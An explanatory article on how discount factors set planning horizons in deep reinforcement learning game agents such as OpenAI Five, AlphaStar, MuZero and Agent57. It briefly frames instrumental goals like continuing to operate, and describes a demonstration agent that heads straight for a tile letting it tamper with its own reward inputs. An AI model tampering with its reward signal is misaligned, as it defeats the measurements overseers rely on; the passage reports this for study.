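# Planning horizons and discounting in deep reinforcement learning game agents

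## How does a discount factor decide how far ahead an agent looks?

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and error. A program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In the late 2010s this method produced programs that could win long and difficult games. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II, and the company's AlphaZero and MuZero played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi better than any human.

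Winning such games takes moves whose benefits come much later, which raises the question of whether the agents could have formed the long-range plans that instrumental goals require. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Money is an everyday example, and gold or territory can be one in a game. For an AI system acting in the wider world, the usual candidates are gaining resources, keeping options open and continuing to operate. Some theorems link the pursuit of these goals to how much an agent values the future.

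An investment of this kind gives up something now for a later reward, so its appeal depends on how much the later reward counts. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, largely determines this. That is a narrower matter than how far ahead an agent thinks, although people often quote the discount factor as a measure of the latter.

### One game of Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one "hero" and gathers gold to make it stronger. The game ends when either ancient is destroyed. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that a game runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, and that OpenAI Five chooses an action on every fourth frame. That makes 7.5 decisions, or steps, a second and about 20,000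 in a game.

The game's *state* at each step includes each unit's position and health and how much gold each player has. Fog hides part of the map, so the agent receives only a partial *observation* of the state. For OpenAI Five, this is about 16,000 numbers that approximate what a human player could find out. The agent then chooses an *action*, such as moving to a spot or attacking a particular enemy. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. OpenAI Five's policy is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable parameters that takes the history of observations and outputs a probability for each available action.

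Training scores the agent with a *reward*, a single number that arrives after each action. The simplest scheme would give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. OpenAI's team added smaller rewards and penalties for events during the game, such as collecting resources or losing a hero, a practice called *reward shaping*. One complete game is an *episode*, and no reward counts after it ends.

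The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, and the agent is trained to maximize the expected return. The actual return isn't known until the game ends, so most of these systems also learn a *value function*, which estimates the expected return from the current situation. If the agent's team loses an important fight twenty minutes into a game, the value estimate should drop at once because defeat is now more likely, even if it is still a long way off. Learning algorithms rely heavily on these estimates to judge actions without waiting for the final result.

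OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are *model-free policies*. At each step, they choose an action by passing the observation through the network once, without generating and comparing possible futures. OpenAI (2018) stated that OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, did not use search. AlphaZero and MuZero are *search-based planners*. Before each move, they explore possible continuations, AlphaZero using the actual rules of the game and MuZero using a learned model.

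An observer can count how many moves ahead a search goes, but a model-free policy has no explicit search to inspect. Any foresight it has is stored in its parameters, perhaps only as a habit of choosing actions that tend to bring reward later, perhaps as something closer to a plan. This is one reason discussions of OpenAI Five focus so much on the discount factor, which is one of the few numbers related to the agent's foresight that its designers specified.

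### The discounted return

A plain sum counts a reward 40 minutes away as heavily as one that arrives now. Most reinforcement learning systems use a weighted sum instead. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the return from step t is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more. With γ = 0 the agent is entirely short-sighted and only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1 the formula is the plain sum again. Murphy's own illustration uses 0.99: a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away contributes 0.86, and one that is 17 steps away contributes 0.84.

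In a task that never ends, discounting keeps the sum of rewards from growing without limit. Dota 2 games end, so this reason doesn't apply to them, and Murphy notes that γ = 1 is acceptable when the length of the task is fixed and known. The remaining reasons to discount are mostly practical. Rewards far in the future depend on thousands of later decisions, many of them the opponent's, so they are a noisy signal for judging one action. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists reducing this noise and the errors in value estimates among the standard uses of discounting. Jaeger and Geiger (2023) write in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that discounting distorts the objective, but that learning may not succeed without it.

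### Turning γ into a length of time

Few people can intuit the difference between a discount factor γ of 0.998 and one of 0.9997, so researchers usually convert γ into a number of steps, in one of several ways.

The most common measure of how far ahead an agent looks is the *discount horizon*, 1/(1−γ). If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its discounted return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.998 this is 500, so the infinite future has the same total weight as 500 undiscounted steps. Many papers call this number the effective horizon or effective planning horizon.

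The *half-life* is the delay k at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. Setting γᵏ = ½ gives k = ln(0.5)/ln(γ). When γ is close to 1, ln(γ) is approximately −(1−γ), so the half-life is about 0.69 times the discount horizon.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines a more flexible measure, the *ε-effective horizon*. This is the smallest number of steps after which the remaining weight is at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of the total. The analyst picks ε, say 1 percent. Under the weighting above, the weight left after k steps is γᵏ/(1−γ) and the total is 1/(1−γ), so the fraction left is γᵏ. Setting γᵏ equal to ε gives k = log_γ(ε), rounded up to a whole step.

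Leike's measure gives the half-life, to within a step, when ε = ½, and very nearly the discount horizon when ε = 1/e, or about 0.37. More than a third of the total weight therefore lies beyond the discount horizon, despite its name. Covering 99 percent of the weight takes about 4.6 discount horizons.

The choice of measure also explains why OpenAI published two different figures for the same discount factor in its own system. The 2018 announcement reports half-lives and gives five minutes for γ = 0.9997. The later paper by Berner and colleagues uses the discount horizon, which comes to more than seven minutes for the same γ. Both figures are correct, and the difference between them does not reflect a change in training.

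### Why γ means nothing without the length of a step

These formulas all give the horizon in steps. Multiplying by the duration of a step converts it to seconds. Berner and colleagues use H = T/(1−γ), where T is 0.133 seconds of game time. In Murphy's example, a step lasts 0.1 seconds, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to 2 seconds.

With γ = 0.998, a Dota 2 agent that makes 7.5 decisions a second has a discount horizon of 67 seconds, which makes its objective extremely short-sighted for that game. If the same agent acted on every frame instead of every fourth, the horizon would shrink to 17 seconds with no change in γ. In chess, where a step is a whole move and Berner and colleagues put a typical game at 80 moves, a win at the end would keep 85 percent of its weight when valued from the opening move.

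To keep how far ahead an agent looks constant in seconds, γ has to change with the length of its time step. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) states that if γ is the discount for one unit of time, the discount for a step of length δ is γ^δ. An agent that used a γ of 0.998 while acting every fourth frame would therefore need the fourth root of 0.998, about 0.9995, to act every frame. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) compares learning algorithms at different step lengths, and rescales γ even for a baseline that leaves rewards and learning rates unscaled, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness".

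Rewards that accrue continuously also need to be scaled to the step length. Cutting the step to a quarter produces four rewards in place of one, so each should be a quarter as large. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds another small mismatch in the usual formula for the return, which gives the first reward full weight even though it arrives one step later. Multiplying the return by γ corrects this. When the step length is fixed, this factor scales every return equally and changes no decisions, so it matters only when comparing agents across different step lengths.

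### Four discount factors in a 45-minute game

At 7.5 decisions a second, a game of exactly 45 minutes has 20,250 steps. The formulas then give the following.

| γ | Discount horizon | Half-life | 99% of the weight falls within | Weight, at the first move, of a win 45 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 500 steps (67 s) | 346 steps (46 s) | 5 min | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.9993 | 1,429 steps (3 min 10 s) | 990 steps (2 min 12 s) | 15 min | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
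| 0.9997 | 3,333 steps (7 min 24 s) | 2,310 steps (5 min 8 s) | 34 min | 0.0023 |
| 1 − 1/6300 | 6,300 steps (14 min) | 4,366 steps (9 min 42 s) | 64 min | 0.040 |

OpenAI Five's training used each of the first three values at some point. (Berner and colleagues label 0.9993 as 180 seconds, but their formula gives 190.) When the discount factor is near 1, small changes to it change the objective greatly. Between 0.998 and 0.9997 it rises by less than 0.2%, but the horizon grows almost sevenfold and the weight of the distant win grows by a factor of nearly 10^15.

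The last column applies only to the first move. Discounting is measured from the current move, so at minute 40 a win at minute 45 is only five minutes away. Its weight is then 1 percent under γ = 0.998, 21 percent under 0.9993, 51 percent under 0.9997 and 70 percent under 1 − 1/6300. The result of the game eventually counts in the objective under even the shortest of these horizons, but it counts earlier under the longer ones.

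### What a small weight does and does not do

An agent can still prefer winning to losing when the weight on winning is only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, because it maximises return by ranking its options against each other. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves this ranking unchanged. The small size of the weight affects the agent's choices only when winning competes with a reward that has a larger weight.

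When the only rewards are for winning and losing, the discount factor alone decides how far ahead an agent looks. Jaeger and Geiger conclude that in chess with such rewards, the only effect of discounting is to favour fast wins over slow ones. This is correct, but a preference for speed can be strong enough to make an agent lose games it could have won. Suppose an agent can choose between an all-out attack that wins in ten minutes half the time and careful play that is certain to win in fifteen, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. With γ = 0.998, five extra minutes multiply the value of a win by 0.011, so the attack is worth about 45 times as much as careful play. With γ = 0.9997 the multiplier is 0.51, and careful play is slightly better. With γ = 1 − 1/6300 it is 0.70, and careful play is clearly better. If a loss is worth −1, the agent also has a reason to drag out a lost game, because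 a later penalty is discounted more.

Shaped rewards compete directly with the reward for winning. Suppose, for illustration, that picking up some gold earns a thousandth of the reward for a win. At the first move under γ = 0.998, that gold outweighs the win by a factor of 400 trillion. Under γ = 0.9997, the win is discounted to 0.0023 of its full value, a little more than twice the value of the gold. So in the short-horizon case, the result of the game has almost no direct effect on how the agent plays the opening. It can have an indirect effect if the events that earn rewards in the next minute or two also help to win. A good shaped reward meets this condition, so a short-horizon agent may play a sound opening because people chose its rewards well.

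OpenAI's announcement describes a contrary case, in which the agents gave up gold to group together and attack towers, which brought them control of the map later on. OpenAI took this as a sign that the system was optimising over a long horizon. The behaviour is also a fair example of an instrumental goal inside a game. We can't tell from the observation alone how much later the benefit came, or whether some other shaped reward came during the wait.

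Estimation error also imposes a practical limit, because a neural network only approximates the value function. A difference of one part in 10¹⁸ would be far too small for any such network to detect, so the exact ranking of options would not guide learning, even though it is mathematically well defined.

Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, with no cut-off at the discount horizon. Under γ = 0.998, a reward 67 seconds away has 37 percent of its full weight, one at 133 seconds has 14 percent and one at 200 seconds has 5 percent. A reward 200 seconds away would therefore count about as much as an immediate one if it were 20 times as large. Statements such as "the agent could not see past three minutes" wrongly treat this gradual decline as a cut-off.

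### Discounting as a chance that the game stops

The discount weights can also represent the probability that the game is still running. Suppose rewards carry full weight, but the game ends with probability 1−γ after every step. The chance that it is still running after k steps is γᵏ, so a reward due then is worth γᵏ times its size on average. Adding up these expected rewards gives the discounted return. Lattimore and Hutter describe this as an agent that dies with probability 1−γ at each step, and Murphy gives the same interpretation.

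An agent with γ = 0.998 therefore has the same objective as a player whose connection has a 1 in 500 chance of failing at each decision. Such a game would last 67 seconds on average before the connection failed. The probability that it would reach minute 45 is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, as shown in the table.

The equivalence is mathematically exact, but it describes Dota 2 matches poorly. With a constant chance of stopping, the expected time remaining is 67 seconds whether the match has just started or has run for 40 minutes. Real matches rarely end in the first minute and usually end within the hour. The discount factor in these agents is a training choice, not the designers' estimate of how long a match lasts.

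Discounting affects whether an agent pursues instrumental goals, such as gathering resources, because these help only if the game lasts long enough for the benefit to arrive. Under a short horizon, resources that take ten minutes to turn into an advantage are usually not worth gathering. The end of the episode also limits how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 1 − 1/6300, 4 percent of the weight at the first move falls after minute 45, when the game is over and there are no rewards left to collect. An agent that learned from single games gets no return from what happens after the game, whatever the value of γ.

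### Plans that survive the passage of time

Multiplying by the same γ at every step is called exponential (or geometric) discounting. Unlike other schemes, it never makes an agent reverse a preference merely because time has passed.

The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+kt) for some constant k. The weight falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Behavioural research suggests that this fits people better. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with k = 1. An agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (+30). It can also go home for a reward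 of 0 instead of buying or instead of exercising. At the start, the full sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, so the agent buys the membership. Once it is at the gym, exercise is immediate, and the remaining steps are worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The agent therefore goes home, with the −1 from the membership and no benefit.

An exponential discounter will not buy a gym membership and then skip the exercise. When the agent is deciding whether to buy, exercise and its benefit together contribute γ(−16 + 30γ). Once it is at the gym, they contribute −16 + 30γ. The two expressions differ only by the factor γ, so they have the same sign for any γ above zero, and an agent that found the membership worth buying also finds the exercise worth doing.

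If the weight of a reward depends only on how far off it is, exponential discounting is the only scheme that keeps preferences consistent over time, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. Consistency requires that the relative weight of two dates stay the same as both draw nearer. Each extra step of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same factor, which gives the sequence γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Lattimore and Hutter extend the theorem to weights that may also depend on the agent's age. This adds a case relevant to games, because an agent that counts every reward equally up to a fixed final date, and nothing afterwards, is also consistent.

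A cut-off that moves along with the agent can make it put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent may collect a payoff once, and the payoff grows while it waits: 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one plans to wait one step and then collect. One step later it faces the same comparison and waits again, so it never collects. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values the payoff at 0.50 now, 0.60 after one step, 0.61 after two and 0.58 after three, so it waits two steps and collects. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game programs which always search to a fixed depth have this kind of moving cut-off. They add that it seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because few strategic games have rewards arranged this way.

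*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports similar results from experiments with a small planning agent. Exponential discounting gave consistent behaviour at every setting, and hyperbolic discounting did so at every measured setting but one. In that case, the agent kept planning to take a small reward for one more step before heading for a larger one, and so never left. Whether an agent with a hyperbolic weighting behaves inconsistently therefore depends on the environment, and it may go a long time without doing so.

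Under exponential discounting, the course of action that is best from the first step is still best at step 10,000, given what has happened since. An agent can therefore carry out a long strategy without storing it, by choosing well afresh at each step. This is true of ideal policies, which trained networks only approximate. Persistence over many minutes could therefore come from either a long-range plan or a good policy with no plan.

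### Four quantities with similar names

The discount factor is part of an agent's objective, and how far ahead the agent searches when it chooses a move is a separate setting. Agents in the software described in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) have a discount function and a separate limit on how many steps ahead they search. In one demonstration, an agent explores a maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. The maze also contains a tile that lets the agent alter its own inputs so that everything registers as maximally rewarding. The agent explores until this second tile is within its search limit of six steps, then goes straight to it.

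In work on game-playing agents, "horizon" can mean four things. The discount horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, describes how heavily the training objective weights later rewards. The training window is the stretch of consecutive steps that one learning update uses, which for OpenAI Five was 16 steps, or about two seconds. Search depth is the number of moves ahead that a search-based planner explores before it acts, and a model-free policy has none. Plan reach is how far into the future a network's activations hold information about the agent's intended actions, provided that information influences what the agent does, and it cannot be calculated from γ.

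## What horizons were OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, AlphaZero and MuZero trained with?

OpenAI Five was trained with a discount horizon of a few minutes. AlphaStar and AlphaZero had no discount, so a win counted in full however far off it was. MuZero had no discount in board games and a discount horizon of about 22 seconds in Atari games.

The table adds two agents for comparison. Rerun is a second Dota 2 agent, which OpenAI trained in 2019 after OpenAI Five beat the world champions. Agent57 is a DeepMind agent from 2020 that plays Atari games. An arrow means the developers raised the value during training.

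| Agent and game | Time per decision | Length of a game | γ | Discount horizon | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 version (Dota 2) | 0.133 s | about 45 min | 0.998 → 0.9997 | 67 s → 7 min 24 s | mostly events during the game |
| OpenAI Five, final version (Dota 2) | 0.133 s | about 45 min | 0.9978 → 0.99984 | 60 s → 14 min | winning, plus events during the game |
| Rerun (Dota 2) | 0.133 s | about 45 min | 0.9993 → 0.9996 | 3 min → 6 min | as for the final OpenAI Five |
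| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 0.37 s on average | about 10 min | 1 | rest of the game | win, draw or loss, plus bonuses for following human strategies |
| AlphaZero (chess, shogi, Go) | one move | about 80 moves in chess, 150 in Go | 1 | rest of the game | win, draw or loss |
| MuZero (chess, shogi, Go) | one move | as for AlphaZero | 1 | rest of the game | win, draw or loss |
| MuZero (Atari) | 0.067 s | up to 30 min | 0.997 | 22 s | points in the game |
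| Agent57 (Atari) | 0.067 s | up to 30 min | 0.99 to 0.9999 | 7 s to 11 min | points, plus a bonus for novelty |

### Two training runs called OpenAI Five

OpenAI published horizons for two different training runs, both called OpenAI Five. Its announcement of June 25, 2018 describes the system as of June 6, when it was beating amateur teams. In its latest run by then, OpenAI had gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes.

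OpenAI Five's horizon was very long by the standards of the time. OpenAI compared it with the longest half-lives in three earlier papers: 0.5 seconds in the paper on PPO, the learning algorithm that OpenAI Five used, 4.4 seconds in the paper on an Atari agent called Rainbow, and 46 seconds in a third paper, also on Atari. OpenAI wrote that most researchers, including its own staff, had expected long horizons to require fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets subgoals for another. OpenAI instead used an existing algorithm with far more computing power.

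The agent that beat the world champions came from a later run, which began five days after the announcement. Berner and colleagues date this run from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. Its discount horizon started at 60 seconds and ended at 840 seconds (14 minutes). The final value is almost twice that of the June version, so the five-minute half-life applies only to that earlier version.

The OpenAI Five team arrived at the 840-second horizon by changing settings during the run when progress levelled off, keeping the changes that seemed to work and reversing others. They did not run a controlled comparison, because separate test runs for each change would have cost too much. Berner and colleagues do not claim that the final settings were the best.

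The agent's style of play changed over the same months. Early on, it favoured large group fights over gathering resources for later. It either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions gathered resources instead of fighting when they were behind. A longer horizon would encourage this change, but the agent was also becoming more skilled and the team was adjusting several other settings, so the timing is weak evidence that the horizon caused it.

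The rewards also affected how much the future counted. A win earned 5, plus up to 5 more for damage to the enemy's ancient, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so the late game produces far more intermediate rewards than the opening. To stop the late game from dominating training, the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for every ten minutes played.

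This scaling acts as a second discount on every reward except the result. Under the final γ, the two discounts together give the smaller rewards a horizon of about 8 minutes, while the horizon for a win stays at 14 minutes, so a single number doesn't fully describe OpenAI Five's horizon. By minute 40 the multiplier has fallen to 0.13, which makes a win worth almost eight times as much relative to a given amount of gold as it would be without the scaling.

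### What a longer horizon added in Dota 2

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by resuming a skilled agent's training several times from the same point, each time with a different horizon. They had trained the agent with a horizon of 180 seconds, and they kept one copy at that horizon as a baseline. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent. They chose a skilled agent because they expected to find long-horizon planning only in agents that already played well.

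Copies with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest horizons tested, which were 6 to 12 minutes. The gains shrank as the horizon grew. Berner and colleagues concluded that their training method could link actions to the rewards they produced many minutes later, and learn behaviour that maximised rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead.

The design is good evidence that the longer horizon caused the improvement, because the copies had the same starting point and differed only in this setting. It is weaker evidence about how far ahead the agents planned, because a higher γ also makes winning more important relative to the smaller rewards. Ten minutes before the end of a game, a win has about 4 percent of its full weight under a 180-second horizon and 43 percent under a 12-minute one. A copy could therefore win more games without any better foresight, because it had stopped collecting gold when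 it should have been finishing the game.

### Rerun

OpenAI trained Rerun to test "surgery", its procedure for carrying trained parameters over to a changed set-up. During the ten months of the original run, the team had changed the game version, the agent's inputs and the network itself more than twenty times, using surgery each time. Rerun started from random parameters with the final set-up. It trained for two months and used about a fifth of the original run's computing power.

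Rerun's horizon began at 180 seconds. About 20 days into training, the team raised it to 360 seconds over a day or two and left it there. When training stopped, Rerun was winning over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, whose horizon had reached 840 seconds.

Rerun's planned schedule would have raised its horizon to 840 seconds, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level first. Berner and colleagues therefore list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that were "ultimately not important". They also write that Rerun would probably have kept improving, partly because its horizon and learning rate had not yet reached OpenAI Five's final settings. Both statements can be true if the longer horizon was unnecessary for reaching OpenAI Five's level but could still have helped beyond it.

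The 98 percent figure doesn't show which horizon is better, because the agents differed in other ways. Berner and colleagues found that the agent that had undergone surgery had levelled off below what a fresh agent could achieve. Rerun also finished with a higher learning rate and with its heroes sharing slightly less of their reward. Still, a six-minute horizon was enough for Rerun to play well above the level that beat the world champions. The resumed-training experiment also showed diminishing returns, so most of the benefit of a longer horizon had probably come by about six minutes.

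The longest horizon Berner and colleagues report is one hour (γ = 0.99996), which they used in a small-scale run that rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. This agent learned much more slowly than a baseline with the full set of rewards and a 180-second horizon, but it still reached a skill rating of 155. On the same scale, a hand-coded opponent scored 100, and a gap of 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80 percent of games.

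After watching its games, Berner and colleagues thought the agent coordinated fights well near the end but played the opening less effectively. Under a one-hour horizon, a win 45 minutes away keeps 47 percent of its full weight, so the agent had a strong incentive to play a good opening. But because it received no reward until the game ended, it had much more trouble learning which early moves led to wins.

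### AlphaStar had no discount, but it had human strategies

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave AlphaStar a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They did not discount rewards, "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games".

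AlphaStar was trained with γ = 1, so the formula 1/(1−γ) has no finite value and only the end of the game limits the horizon. Its games last about ten minutes, which is close to OpenAI Five's discount horizon in clock time. But at the first move, AlphaStar's objective counts a win at full weight, while OpenAI Five's final γ gives a win 45 minutes later 4 percent of full weight.

AlphaStar also has no fixed step length. The game advances every 45 milliseconds, but with each action the agent decides when to look at the game again. The delay averages 370 milliseconds and can last several seconds, so the agent makes roughly 1,600 decisions in a ten-minute game. Discounting each decision would have given the agent an incentive to act less often, because longer delays would leave fewer steps before a future win.

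Removing the discount made AlphaStar's training objective cover the whole game, but the agent still had to discover how to win. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To discover that air units might be better, it would have to build them and use them well, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Any clumsy attempt would do worse than its existing strategy. Random exploration is very unlikely to succeed under these conditions, so the team used records of human games.

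The network first learned to imitate humans from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. After this stage alone, it ranked above 84 percent of human players. Reinforcement learning then improved it, but with a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the network trained only by imitation. In some training games, the team also gave the agent a human player's strategy and rewarded it for staying close to it. The strategy consisted of a build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a summary of the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared later.

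A build order is a long-range plan, because what a player builds in the opening determines which army is available minutes later. AlphaStar got many of these plans from people, by imitating human build orders throughout its training. In its ranked games against people, it chose its own strategy without being given a build order, but it still used the network trained on human ones. It finished above 99.8 percent of ranked players.

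Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar without parts of the human data to measure how much that data contributed. They compared the versions by Elo rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
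| The same, plus the penalty for departing from that network | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human build orders and unit summaries | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores zero by definition, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. The version trained without human data scored below 418, although it was also trained to win. In this experiment, giving full weight to a distant win was clearly not enough to produce a competent strategy.

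The comparison used only one map, one race matchup and at most 10 billion training steps, so a longer run without human data might have closed some of the gap. It also can't separate gains in strategy from gains in tactics. The build orders and summaries added 140 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 69 percent against the version without them. The penalty added 380 points, equivalent to about 90 percent, but it preserved everything the network had learned from people, including how to control units in a fight. It is therefore uncertain how much of AlphaStar's long-range strategy came from people, but the lack of a discount can't explain all of it.

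### Board games without a discount

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) scored each finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and trained the network to predict that score from each position. Capturing a queen earned no reward in itself. The network could learn whether the capture helped only from the game's result, which might come dozens of moves later.

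*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaZero's rewards as undiscounted and gives MuZero's discount factor in board games as 1, which also means no discounting.

Without a discount, the value of a position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A certain win is worth 1 whether it takes five moves or a hundred, so the agent has no direct incentive to win quickly. In one of the ten games that Silver and colleagues published against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won on its 117th move. During training, however, the team stopped very long games of chess and shogi and counted them as draws, so an agent that took too long to win would get a draw instead.

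### Atari, from seven seconds to eleven minutes

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with a discount factor of 0.997 on a set of 57 Atari 2600 games commonly used to test game agents. They took the value from R2D2, an earlier model-free agent, because reusing existing settings was simpler.

MuZero repeats each action for four frames. Since 108,000 frames last 30 minutes, the game runs at 60 frames a second and MuZero makes 15 decisions a second. The discount horizon of 333 steps is therefore 22 seconds, and the half-life is 15 seconds. A full 30-minute episode has 27,000 decisions, more than a typical game of Dota 2. At the first decision, a reward at the end of the episode has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻³⁶.

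Many Atari games award points often enough for a 22-second horizon to work well, and MuZero set a record for the average score across the 57 games. Skiing is an exception. The player skis downhill through a series of gates and tries to finish quickly. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) explains that the only reward is a penalty at the end, proportional to the time taken plus five seconds for every missed gate. MuZero scored −29,968, worse than both random play (about −17,098) and the human benchmark (−4,337).

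Besides hiding the result from the agent, discounting may have given it a reason to delay the finish. Each extra second on the slope increases the final penalty but also postpones it, which reduces its weight. Once the total time, including any added for missed gates, exceeds the discount horizon, the postponement outweighs the increase. With a 22-second horizon, an agent on a run longer than 22 seconds would do better by its own objective if it delayed the finish. With γ = 0.9999, the horizon is about 11 minutes, and finishing sooner is better on any run shorter than that. Schrittwieser and colleagues don't give this explanation, and an agent that had failed to learn the game could also score badly. MuZero failed at some other games for reasons that had little to do with the discount. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the main difficulty is finding any reward.

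Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that R2D2 could beat the human benchmark at Skiing when they raised its discount factor to 0.9999. The same setting made training very unstable across the full set of 57 games and lowered overall performance, so no single horizon seemed to suit them all.

Agent57's network learns 32 policies together, each with its own discount factor and bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so no single discount factor has to be chosen in advance. The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999, which gives discount horizons from 7 seconds to 11 minutes. Policies with a large novelty bonus have short horizons because novelty rewards are frequent, while policies trained mostly on game score can have long ones. At the start of each episode, a separate algorithm chooses a policy, favouring those with high recent scores but still trying others. It compares policies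 by their undiscounted score over the whole episode, so a short-horizon policy gets no advantage from doing well on its own discounted objective.

The algorithm's choices differed widely between games. In Skiing, it soon settled on a long horizon. In Hero, it generally chose a short horizon and a large novelty bonus throughout. In Gravitar, Beam Rider and several others, it started with short horizons and moved to longer ones as the agent improved.

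With this method, Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. MuZero had a higher average score but had beaten the benchmark on only 51. Agent57 passed the benchmark on its first 51 games within 5 billion frames of training, but Skiing, the last, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play at normal speed. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high discount factor, which makes returns vary more and so requires more training data.

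## How can an agent learn about effects minutes away from fragments lasting seconds?

OpenAI Five trained on short fragments rather than whole games. The machines that played its training games sent their data in segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. The learning algorithm then split each segment into 16 windows of 16 steps, about two seconds each. Yet the final discount horizon was 14 minutes, about 25 segments or nearly 400 windows. The value function made this possible by carrying information about later rewards back from each fragment to the one before it.

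Berner and colleagues switched from collecting complete games to short segments because complete games took too long. They ran at about half speed and could take two hours, and by the time the data arrived, the network had been updated thousands of times. Learning from games played by such an old version was often useless or harmful.

The 16-step window limits how the network learns to use its memory. OpenAI Five's network is built around an LSTM, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. During training, the algorithm traced errors back through at most 16 steps to adjust what the LSTM stores. The memory itself can last longer, but no update directly trained the network to store a fact for use a minute later. The inputs reduced this problem by including some older information. For example, when an enemy hero disappeared into the fog, the network kept receiving the data from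 when the hero was last seen.

### How a late reward reaches an early decision

The simplest way to train a value function is to wait until the game ends, add up the rewards and move each estimate towards the total. Bootstrapping replaces the wait with a later estimate. In its basic form, temporal-difference (TD) learning, the update after each step is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, r the reward in between, and α (alpha) a learning rate between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the *TD error*. It compares the old estimate V(s) with one that includes a real reward and starts from a point one step closer to the outcome.

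Suppose a game has five positions, A to E, which the agent passes through in order. The only reward is 1, for the step from E to the end. γ is 0.9, α is 1, and every value starts at 0. The values after each game are as follows.

| Games played | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
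| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first game, the TD error is zero until the last step, so only E changes. In the second game, the step from D to E earns no reward but leads to a state worth 1, which gives D a value of 0.9. The reward's effect moves back one position per game until it reaches A. Each update uses only one step, but the final value of A is exactly the discounted value of a win five steps later. With a more realistic learning rate, the values rise gradually. At α = 0.5, the value of A is only 0.02 after five games.

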